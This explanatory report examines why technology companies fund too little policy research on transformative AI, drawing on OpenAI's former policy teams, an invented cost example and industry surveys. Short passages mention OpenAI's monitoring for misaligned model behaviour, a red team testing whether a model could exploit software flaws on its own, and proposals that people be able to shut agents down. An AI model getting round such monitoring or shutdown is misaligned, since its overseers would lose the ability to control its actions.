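# How technology companies support or neglect policy research on transformative AI

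## What this research is and where it sits inside a company

Policy research on transformative AI is the study of what governments, companies and the public should do if AI changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers try to work out which rules, institutions and company practices advanced AI calls for, rather than argue for a position a company has already agreed on. Some of this work is done at universities and nonprofits, and some at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies hold much of the evidence but can lose money because of what it shows.

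Rosie Campbell did this work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until late 2024. In her farewell message to colleagues she was glad that the company had supported "the neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research" that becomes important once people take transformative AI seriously. She named three of her topics. One was tests for dangerous capabilities, which check whether a model could, for example, help someone mount a cyberattack. Another was digital sentience, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally. She had also worked on how to govern AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. She left because OpenAI had dissolved her team, AGI Readiness, and she could no longer see a place for the work there. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

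Her other descriptions of the job fit the message. In Roots of Progress' *Rosie Campbell*, a profile written while she still worked there, she said her Policy Frontiers team aimed to anticipate "neglected but important" policy issues. Testifying in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as Piedmont Exedra reported, she recalled that the Readiness team had worried in particular about power concentrating in a small number of companies, which is a delicate subject for a company's own staff. She now runs Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that, according to Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, studies the potential moral status of AI systems, so she still works on at least one of the weird topics.

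### What "transformative" means

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that sets off a change in society "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. Because that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed test. AI passes it by meeting any one of these descriptions:

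- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, so by 2036, at 10% or more.

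Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to count as transformative, even if it did most other things badly. An AGI would very likely qualify too, though Karnofsky did not call that certain. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper, argues that older terms such as "human-level AI" and AGI imply that people should worry mostly about systems that are human-like or sufficiently general.

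Another drawback of the term "AGI" is that companies define it differently. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has proposed five levels of AGI, according to an overview of the definitions by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The Decoder relayed a report that an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI had tied AGI to returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

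Readers tend to take "transformative" to mean a smaller change than intended. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, found that most people misunderstood the definition, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. On the six measures of human welfare and empowerment that he charted, the industrial revolution was a bigger change than the Black Death or the two world wars. People inside companies also understate the term. At a public event that OpenAI summarised, Josh Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, compared AI to the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions, but the internet revolution is too small for that list on Muehlhauser's scale.

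### Four kinds of work that share a corridor

Policy research starts from an open question. When GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, set up a policy team, the team's questions included whether controlling computing power is a good way to govern AI, how a company's board can best oversee its managers, and whether regulators should target large general-purpose models. Miles Brundage led this sort of work at OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he mentions a paper he worked on, which argued that computing hardware is a good point of control because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and has an extremely concentrated supply chain.

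Public policy staff, including lobbyists, present a company's established views to governments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says its Public Policy team works where the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls and infrastructure investment. A typical output is the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) issued on 3 June, with priorities ranging from the safety of frontier models to energy. Such an agenda can be well informed and correct, but its purpose is to state a view, and other people have to find out whether that view is wrong. Public policy teams grow when legislatures are more active. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI was enlarging its policy team in September 2026, while efforts to regulate AI intensified across the United States.

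Technical safety research is about whether models do what their developers intend, and whether anyone would notice if they did not. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published an account of the layered monitoring it uses to catch misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by its models early enough for staff to step in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox's code and then tested whether the model could exploit them on its own.

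Responsible-AI work deals with products that people use today. Its outputs at OpenAI include parental controls for teenagers' accounts and Trusted Contact, a feature meant to connect users with real-world support in serious situations. People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer* mentions both. This is probably the easiest work to mistake for policy research, because the methods can be identical. In *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, a job advertisement, OpenAI seeks a social scientist to run experiments on how AI affects well-being, learning and trust. Such a study differs from Campbell's mostly because it measures the effects of a product already in use, whereas Campbell's team tried to anticipate problems that had barely arrived.

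Companies' teams do not match these distinctions neatly. Anthropic's research institute, launched in March 2026, combines the Frontier Red Team with economists and social scientists, while Public Policy sits outside it. OpenAI took a different approach a few months later with a small team called Strategic Futures. Its head, Dean Ball, announced in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that the team would report to the chief strategy officer and cover both proposals for legislation and the company's internal governance. The same people may therefore study an open question and draft the company's answer to it. Brundage's teams crossed another boundary by starting OpenAI's programme for outsiders to probe its models and leading work on its first several system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing and risks.

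So a team's name is weak evidence of what it does. It is more useful to ask whether a study could contradict the company's position, and what would happen to a study that did.

### How a study moves through a company

Public accounts tend to cover parts of this route, and Brundage's is among the fullest. A hypothetical study can show how the parts fit together. Suppose a researcher at a frontier company wants to know whether AI agents are taking over the work of junior office staff, and what governments should do if they are.

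Someone has to agree that the question is worth paying a researcher to study. In the OpenAI advertisement, the scientist "owns" each study from start to finish but develops the research agenda in partnership with product and policy teams. A manager or the executive above them can stop a study at this stage. Often a question goes unstudied without anyone rejecting it. Brundage wrote that he had no time for various topics he thought important, and a question dropped for lack of time leaves no record of a refusal.

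Company researchers have a large advantage over professors in access to data. Anthropic says its institute has information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". OpenAI's scientist would be able to link records of how people use its products to surveys and experiments. Whoever controls those records can block a study or quietly narrow it, for example by releasing the logs of only one product, which limits the researcher to questions about that product.

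A company can set detailed limits on what outsiders may see and whom they may talk to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named four organisations whose staff would examine the company's safety work from the inside. The assessments are technical, but a policy researcher would face the same limits. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

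Suppose the draft finds that agents are displacing junior staff. It then goes to publication review, the company's check before release, where reviewers can delay, change or stop it. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some constraints were reasonable for any company. But one reason he gave for leaving was that publishing was difficult, because so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles. That seems at odds with the Charter, in which OpenAI expected to publish less research overall but to place more importance on sharing work on safety, policy and standards.

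A lot depends on the grounds on which a company may block publication. Ball negotiated freedom from any preapproval for his own newsletter, with exceptions for matters such as litigation and unreleased products, but we can infer little from this about his team's papers. Apollo Research, one of the four outside organisations, got a more explicit rule, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

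Company leaders can also put pressure on authors outside the formal review. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had "laid into" Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Junior researchers are less able than directors to withstand such pressure.

Once released, a study enters a political debate in which the company has its own position. Executives who control the timing can delay it by a few months, which can have the same effect as refusing to release it if a legislature votes in the meantime. The company may also want its researchers to help make its case. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, described a tension between research and advocacy in a farewell message covered by eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Readers may discount even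 an honest study. Brundage thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He also complained that it was hard to argue from inside the industry that policymakers needed to act urgently, because others often dismissed such claims as hype.

A finding can matter without any of this if it reaches the people who run the company. Brundage's last job at OpenAI was to advise its executives and board, and he told them what he thought the company still lacked. The system cards suggest that research staff could change practice. But executives can keep a finding from having any effect by doing nothing, and outsiders will seldom know.

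The team must also last long enough to finish its work. When Brundage left OpenAI, he was arranging to move some of his team's projects to another group there, Mission Alignment. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the company's staff changes, reports that OpenAI dissolved that group too, in February 2026.

Seven conditions follow from this route. They work as questions that anyone can put to any company's research:

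1. Whom do the researchers report to? An executive responsible for strategy or government relations has different reasons to back a question than a head of research has.
2. Who can stop publication, and on what grounds? A right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a right to remove bad news.
3. How secure is the money? A budget that one executive can end in an afternoon gives researchers a reason to avoid questions that would annoy that executive.
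4. What data do the researchers see, and who decides? Without internal records, a company team knows little more than a university does.
5. How do findings reach decisions? There may be a regular route to executives or the board, or the researchers may depend on somebody choosing to read the paper.
6. How separate is the research from lobbying? Shared managers or shared duties make it harder to publish a result that contradicts what the company is telling legislators.
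7. What protects the staff? Researchers need to know what happens to their jobs, and to their freedom to speak after leaving, if they report something unwelcome.

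## Why companies pay for too little of it

A company could satisfy all seven conditions and still pay for very little research. Its spending depends on how much a study is worth to the company, which is usually a small fraction of what the study is worth to everyone else. Five things keep the spending down. Most of the benefit goes to other people, and it tends to come late, if at all. Opponents can use the findings against the company. Release schedules leave little time for the work, and outsiders give less weight to what a company publishes about itself.

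In economics, "too little" means less than would be worth buying if someone added up the benefits to everybody. A company can spend a good deal on policy research, and its executives can sincerely want the answers, and it can still fall short of that level.

### Benefits that go to others, and arrive late

Economists first made the argument about science in general. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, Richard Nelson (1959) argued that much of the value of basic research comes from uses the firm has no part in, perhaps in another industry. A firm that weighs a project's cost against only its own expected profit will therefore turn down projects that would be good value for society. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) put more weight on the properties of information. Information can be expensive to produce but costs almost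 nothing to reuse, so ideally everyone who could use it would get it for free. But a firm that gives it away earns nothing from it. Selling it is difficult too, because buyers cannot judge information until they have seen it, by which point they no longer need to buy it.

Policy research is a more extreme case than most of what Nelson and Arrow had in mind. A company can patent a chemical process or use it secretly in its own factory. It can't do either with, say, the finding that AI agents are replacing junior office staff and that wage insurance would help those people more than a tax on agents. The staff would benefit, as would governments that avoid passing a bad law, but the company can't charge them. Competitors can read the paper the day it comes out without having contributed anything.

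Companies do gain something from funding policy research, since a serious policy team probably makes them more attractive employers. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected by hand the responsible-AI principles of over 8,700 firms and linked them to the firms' AI job advertisements, academic papers and patents. They argue that AI scientists strongly advocate responsible practices, and that competition to hire them pushes firms to commit to such principles. The same competition may encourage firms to fund policy research. But publishing principles costs much less than employing a research team, and recruits may not learn until after they join whether a company has done more than publish principles.

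Nelson and Arrow also expected firms to be reluctant to fund research with distant and uncertain results. Research on transformative AI benefits people only if AI changes society a great deal, the researchers picked the right question years in advance, and a government acts on the answer. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. That was enough to interest a philanthropic funder, but it would be unlikely to persuade a manager who has to justify next year's budget.

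Delay probably explains little on its own, though, because the same companies spend enormous sums on training models, where returns are also uncertain. But the developer of a successful model keeps much of the profit, while most of the gains from a successful policy study go to people who didn't pay for it.

### Findings that opponents can use

Nelson's firm risks only that a research project turns out to be useless, but a frontier AI company can pay for a study and be worse off because the study succeeded. If the study finds that the company's chatbot makes some teenagers dependent on it, regulators have grounds for a new rule and customers have a reason to leave. The study can also be used against the company in court. Whether a company is liable, and for how much, often depends partly on what it knew, and an internal study is good evidence of that. Plaintiffs have already used Meta's internal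 research this way.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that detailed logs of how people use a model can show bias, privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour. They describe the secrecy around such logs as "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". Their evidence is mostly circumstantial. They cite lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's companion bots were addictive by design and encouraged self-harm among teenagers, along with nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers, and infer how a sensible company would respond. They do not document any company deciding to withhold a particular dataset for fear of a lawsuit, which would be hard for an outsider to do.

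Legal risk also affects which studies companies choose. A study that might turn up something alarming carries much more of this risk than one likely to be reassuring, so even a company with a large research budget has a reason to spend it on the safer questions.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a study costs $2 million and is worth $200 million to society. A company that could carry it out would get 1% of that value, or $2 million, perhaps by fixing a product before customers complained. There is also a 10% chance that the finding leads to a lawsuit or a new rule that costs the company $30 million, which is an expected cost of $3 million. The company's $2 million benefit only covers the price of the study, so it expects to lose $3 million overall, although society would be $198 million better off after paying for the study.

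If five similar companies split the cost of the research, each pays $0.4 million and still gains $2 million, but also faces its own $3 million of expected legal costs, so each expects to lose $1.4 million.

Finally, suppose a law would reveal the finding anyway, for example by requiring companies to give incident records to a regulator whose staff would notice the same pattern. The company then bears the $3 million cost whether or not it pays for the study, so that cost is no longer a reason not to pay. A company acting alone breaks even, and the five acting together gain $1.6 million each.

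| Who pays, and whether the finding would come out anyway | Benefit to each company | Each company's share of the study's cost | Expected legal cost added by the study | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company; no disclosure duty | $2m | $2m | $3m | –$3m |
| Five companies; no disclosure duty | $2m | $0.4m | $3m | –$1.4m |
| One company; disclosure duty | $2m | $2m | $0 | $0 |
| Five companies; disclosure duty | $2m | $0.4m | $0 | +$1.6m |

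The five companies' loss depends on the size of the legal risk. At a 10% chance, sharing the cost can't prevent a loss, because even a free study would bring each company $2 million and an expected legal cost of $3 million. If the chance were 5%, the expected legal cost would be $1.5 million and each of the five would come out $0.1 million ahead, although a company acting alone would still lose $1.5 million.

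It also assumes that each company faces the full risk separately, which makes sense for a finding about the whole industry, such as the effect of chatbots on teenagers. But suppose the study has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, that the fault would be at just one of the five companies, and that nobody knows beforehand which one. Each company then has a 2% chance of paying the $30 million, an expected loss of $0.6 million, and each expects to gain $1 million from the shared study. It may therefore be easier for pooled funds to study faults that any one member might turn out to have than faults that all members share.

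The gain of $1.6 million depends on each company receiving its own $2 million. If the five had to share a single $2 million, they would only break even under the disclosure duty. The gain also depends on a binding agreement, because a company that drops out once the others are committed can read the published study for free and keep the whole $2 million.

If the company discounted future money at 10% a year, $2 million arriving in ten years would be worth about $0.77 million today. Even with the disclosure duty, a lone company would then lose about $1.2 million, and each of the five would gain only about $0.4 million. The example also assumes that a company treats a 10% chance of losing $30 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $3 million, but a cautious board would consider the risk worse than the certain loss.

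The wording of the duty may matter most. If a law only made companies publish the studies they carry out, a company could still avoid the $3 million by not doing the study. Such a law could even reduce research, because companies would lose whatever chance they had of keeping an awkward result private. The duty changes the decision only if it covers the underlying records, so that a company can't protect itself by not studying them. Strauss and colleagues propose something close to this, with tiered access to companies' logs for researchers, auditors and regulators, and legal protection for companies that take part. They compare it to the rules for US banks, which must report suspicious transactions but are shielded from lawsuits when they do so in good faith.

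### Work that has to wait for the launch

The example treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the people who would commission or use a study work to deadlines set by others, and the company can neglect research without anyone having weighed its costs and benefits.

The best-known account of this comes from 2023. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The ethics staff mostly found product teams friendly. Their trouble was with how the companies worked:

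- Authority centred on product launches, so an ethics concern that might delay one risked going unaddressed.
- Companies rewarded staff by metrics related to financial gain, and the benefits of ethics work were hard to put into numbers.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships and institutional knowledge that ethics staff relied on.

Individuals took personal risks to raise problems, and those from marginalised backgrounds took the largest. The study's sample is small and not random. The researchers contacted over 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the study may have missed both the worst cases and people with no complaints.

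Microsoft faced two of these obstacles in the same year. In *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023), Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had eliminated its ethics and society team, which worked to turn Microsoft's AI principles into product design. The team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, whom Microsoft laid off in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. According to the article, an executive had told staff in 2022 that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. Both accounts can be true, because a company can employ more people to write rules while cutting those who work closely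 enough on a product to slow it down.

All of that predates most of today's products. A newer review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), covers 161 studies of industry staff published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies often do not prioritize responsible-AI work over other AI development. Many also describe leaders resisting the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Startups do worse than large companies because they may not survive a slow year.

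Deng and colleagues also found improvement. Before 2022, interviewers often met staff who had never used the standard software for measuring a model's fairness, and some had never heard of it. Since 2023, many have used it routinely. Documentation of models now counts towards some employees' performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint about metrics in Ali's interviews. Dedicated jobs have become more common, although staff still report being far outnumbered by the teams that build the models.

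This improvement probably helps policy research less than it helps other responsible-AI work. It is much easier for a manager to check that someone has run a fairness test or filled in a form than to judge whether they have thought well about how to govern AI agents three years from now. Consistent with this guess, the review reports that companies lack "policy-oriented roles" and that people in such roles, or similar ones in design and user research, often have little job security.

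The figure "120 of 161" counts papers that mention a problem, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of companies have it. Interviews supplied the evidence in 106 of the papers, with an average of 27 participants, and people who agree to discuss obstacles to their work have probably met some. About 80% of the papers included participants in the United States, while only nine included anyone in Asia. Still, it is unlikely that so many separate research teams all happened to interview unrepresentative people.

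Studies repeatedly point to regulation as something that works. Deng and colleagues describe staff using the EU's AI Act and privacy law, sometimes before the rules apply, to persuade managers to pay for responsible-AI work. In a policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali and colleagues likewise suggested that government rules could give leaders a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect workers who raise concerns. A rule with a deadline can compete with a product launch for priority. The danger is that companies will do only what the rule requires, which may be no more than completing a checklist.

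### Readers who discount the result

Even if a company pays for a careful study and publishes all of it, many readers will trust it less than they would the same study from a university. They have good reason to, because studies tend to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them, a pattern researchers call the funding effect. This can happen without fraud, through the choice of which question to study or which draft to finish.

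If readers discount all company research to the same degree, a careful company gets no more credit than a careless one. It does all the work that rigour requires but receives only part of the benefit, so it has less reason to be rigorous next time. Outsiders may also distrust both reassuring and alarming results, taking the first for public relations and the second for a boast about how powerful the product is. Brundage encountered the second reaction when others dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype.

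The review by Deng and colleagues is open to this suspicion too, because five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. But its main finding, that companies neglect responsible AI, is unflattering to their employer's industry, so there is little reason to suspect a slant in the employer's favour. The passages on progress deserve a closer look, though most of the evidence behind them comes from outside the industry. Of the reviewed papers, 87% had academic authors and about 20% had authors from industry.

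A company can earn more trust by giving up control, for example by letting outsiders see the data and publish whatever they find. But this also makes it easier for a damaging result to reach a regulator or a court, so the company's lawyers often have the most reason to resist the measures that would make a study believable. This conflict is perhaps the hardest part of the problem to solve with money.

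### What companies have published

If the five causes matter, they should affect what companies publish. Two projects have counted papers on a large scale, but neither separates out policy research on transformative AI, so they provide evidence only about related research.

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (May 2024), by Ahmed and colleagues, found that most AI firms did little or no research on responsible AI. The firms also covered a narrower range of topics than universities did, and patents rarely cited the responsible-AI literature. These findings may not describe the industry now. The patent result is also weak evidence about policy research, since inventors would have little reason to cite a paper on labour law, for example.

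Strauss and colleagues extended the count to March 2025. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers about safety and reliability, a category that included policy work. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to risks such as misinformation and persuasion. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to each one's share of the authors.

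About 4% of company papers dealt with these high-risk areas, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by companies, but universities hardly did better. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but the gap varied widely by topic. On accuracy, which covers problems like false statements and coding errors, the companies published 24 papers and the universities 28. On misinformation, the companies published 8 and the universities 53. On what the researchers call behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion, the companies published 6 and the universities 16, and no paper from either group covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. A company gets much of the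 benefit from studying inaccurate answers because they annoy its paying customers, whereas misinformation mostly harms other people. The numbers are small and come from a crude search, which for medicine looked for words like "hospital" and "clinician" and would have missed a paper that used none of them, but the pattern fits Nelson's argument.

The five causes explain less well why the companies' papers concentrated on testing models before release and on alignment, which means getting models to do what their developers intend. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives and to a philosophy focused on unlikely but catastrophic events. If they are right about the philosophy, companies will sometimes fund research whose benefits are distant. But alignment research also makes models easier to use and sell, which a study of how to share the gains from automation does not.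 That may be why companies fund alignment much more readily than studies like that, though both are long-range research.

Counts of published papers also miss research that companies keep private. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which contain some of the companies' more detailed work on risks, and did not collect papers from Meta's website. So their figures show that the public gets little research on these topics from companies, but they don't measure how much the companies know.

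### Is research what is missing?

Some people who brief officials think this complaint is misdirected, because the world already has plenty of good proposals but lacks the political will to carry them out. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave its best-rated company 35%, while a company that copied every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Governments have been slow too. Experts have long recommended that firms selling made-to-order DNA check each order for dangerous sequences, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned the idea, but in mid-2026 screening was still not mandatory in the US. If nobody acts on existing findings, paying for more looks like a way to put off a decision.

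This argument is strong for measures that experts already understand, such as DNA screening, where another paper would probably add very little. It is weaker for open questions, several of which fall to policy researchers at AI companies. Nobody has a list of agreed measures on digital sentience for governments to adopt. Policymakers who are willing to act still can't establish whether agents are displacing junior staff if the relevant records are on a company's servers.

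The shortages of evidence and political will also affect each other. In the worked example, a disclosure duty turned a study that no company would fund into one that five companies would gladly fund together. Passing such a duty takes political will, and would be a reasonable use of it for a government that has only a little. Evidence can also create political will, though less reliably than researchers like to think, since officials often dismiss results that experts find alarming. The objection is strongest against another general think tank report and weaker against research that uses evidence only companies hold.

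### If AI is a normal technology

The other objection is that the premise is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process by which people and organisations adopt them, each of which can go only so fast. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rebuild their production lines and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly in areas such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous, and they think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. If they are right, the sudden upheaval that companies neglect to research probably will not happen.

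"AI as Normal Technology" disagrees with the people most worried about transformative AI mainly over how fast the change will come and whether AI systems could escape human control. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean "minor". The industrial revolution took decades, so AI could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense and still arrive at the pace the essay describes. AI models have become far more capable since the essay came out in April 2025, which casts doubt on its claims about the limits of what AI can do. That progress matters less to its argument about adoption, because a better model does not by itself change how an organisation such as a hospital works.

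If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, some research should shift from how to contain a superhuman system to how people use AI at work and what goes wrong when they do. In their essay, they ask policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a goal, partly by funding research and collecting better information on how people use AI and how it fails. Strauss and colleagues found few company papers on topics close to these.

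Companies would also be no more willing to pay if the stakes were lower. In the worked example, suppose the study is worth $20 million to society instead of $200 million. Society would still gain $18 million by paying for it. A company that gets 1% of the value would receive $0.2 million, leaving it with a net loss of $4.8 million if it acted alone. Even with the disclosure duty, five companies sharing the cost would lose $0.2 million each. The study would be worth its $2 million cost to society unless the original estimate was at least a hundred times too high.

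## OpenAI's policy research and AGI Readiness teams, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI funded policy research on transformative AI for about six years, first through a team called Policy Research and later through one called AGI Readiness. The researchers wrote papers on how governments should regulate the most capable models and changed how OpenAI tested its own models. Miles Brundage led both teams. When he left in October 2024, OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness and moved its staff to other groups.

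### From the Policy team to AGI Readiness

Brundage joined OpenAI's Policy team in 2018 as a research scientist. He had previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at a US government energy research agency, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank IFP. OpenAI was still a research laboratory without a commercial product, and its policy researchers wrote papers with the people who built the models. In February 2019, he and six colleagues, including the two lead authors on the technical paper for the language model GPT-2, published a paper on the model's policy implications.

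Few of Brundage's early co-authors stayed at OpenAI. Three of those six, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, an article on Brundage's departure, only five of the 29 OpenAI authors on four of his papers from 2019 and 2020 still worked there in October 2024. Five years is a long time at a startup, so the figure isn't in itself a sign of trouble.

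Brundage became head of Policy Research and then senior advisor for AGI Readiness, and he managed dozens of people over the years. When he left, he said the advisor job covered whether OpenAI could responsibly handle more powerful systems and whether the world could. The second question included how governments should regulate OpenAI. He thanked his managers in his farewell post without naming them, so it is hard to tell which executive could have overruled him.

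Brundage's job may have narrowed over time. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that it once covered safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance, but ended up concerned only with a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired people with political experience to deal with governments, including Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. Meyer suggested that they had taken over some of Brundage's near-term policy work. Brundage did not respond to Meyer's questions before publication, and his own definition of readiness covered "increasingly capable AI systems" in general, not only superhuman AGI.

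Besides the paper on computing hardware, the teams' published work included a 2023 paper on AI agents, in which Brundage, Campbell and other colleagues proposed, among other things, that a person should approve an agent's riskiest actions and always be able to shut it down. OpenAI staff also worked with CSET, a Georgetown University centre for research on security and technology, and with Stanford's Internet Observatory on a January 2023 report about the use of language models in covert propaganda. Most of these papers are difficult to connect to any decision at OpenAI, but the teams' work on testing and regulation is easier to trace.

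### Red teaming and the first system cards

Brundage's teams changed what OpenAI did before a launch by starting an external red teaming programme and working on system cards. Red teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before release. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe the model, and it used some of their findings to train GPT-4 to refuse requests for help with making dangerous chemicals. It then published a system card describing problems that remained.

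The programme gave the company more information but gave the testers no power over the launch date. Meyer, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o in 2024. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers called as a witness in his lawsuit, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to a second-hand account in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The jury later sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the verdict doesn't show whether Campbell's account was accurate.

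Brundage has since helped write a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which Kahn (2026) described in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Level 1, the lowest, involves some testing by third parties with limited access, much like the outside evaluations that AI companies already commission. Level 4 would be rigorous enough to support an international treaty. Brundage told Kahn that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts, so "they kind of write their own rules". His teams had written some of OpenAI's rules, which the company could change after he left.

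### Regulation and the California bill

The teams' research on regulation had much less visible effect on the company. In 2023 Brundage and many co-authors published a paper proposing that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report on their work, and have some means of enforcing compliance. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Obsolete called it the first major binding AI safety bill in the United States, and noted that OpenAI formally opposed it despite having long supported regulation in public. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, less than four weeks before Brundage announced he was leaving.

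OpenAI's stated objection was that the federal government, not individual states, should make such rules. That position is compatible with every proposal in the 2023 paper, so the company did not strictly contradict its own researchers. But Congress was nowhere near passing an equivalent law, and OpenAI helped defeat the only such bill that was close to taking effect. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda listed the safety of frontier models among its priorities, but it is unclear whether the earlier work of Brundage's teams influenced this.

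I think the two cases differ in who did the work. The researchers ran the red-teaming programme and wrote much of the system cards themselves, so they put their ideas into practice as they worked. They could only advise on legislation, and other staff decided what to tell California's government.

### The dispute over Helen Toner's paper

A year before Brundage left, OpenAI's chief executive clashed with Helen Toner, one of its directors, over a policy paper. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown and sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET. The paper is about costly signals, meaning statements or actions that will hurt a government or company if it fails to keep its word. A public promise to test a model is one example, because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. One of the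 three case studies covers how companies release language models. *Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a costly signal of restraint, and it lists criticisms of OpenAI over copyright and how easily users got around its safety controls.

In an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quoted, Altman said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating a leak of users' personal information. He wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight".

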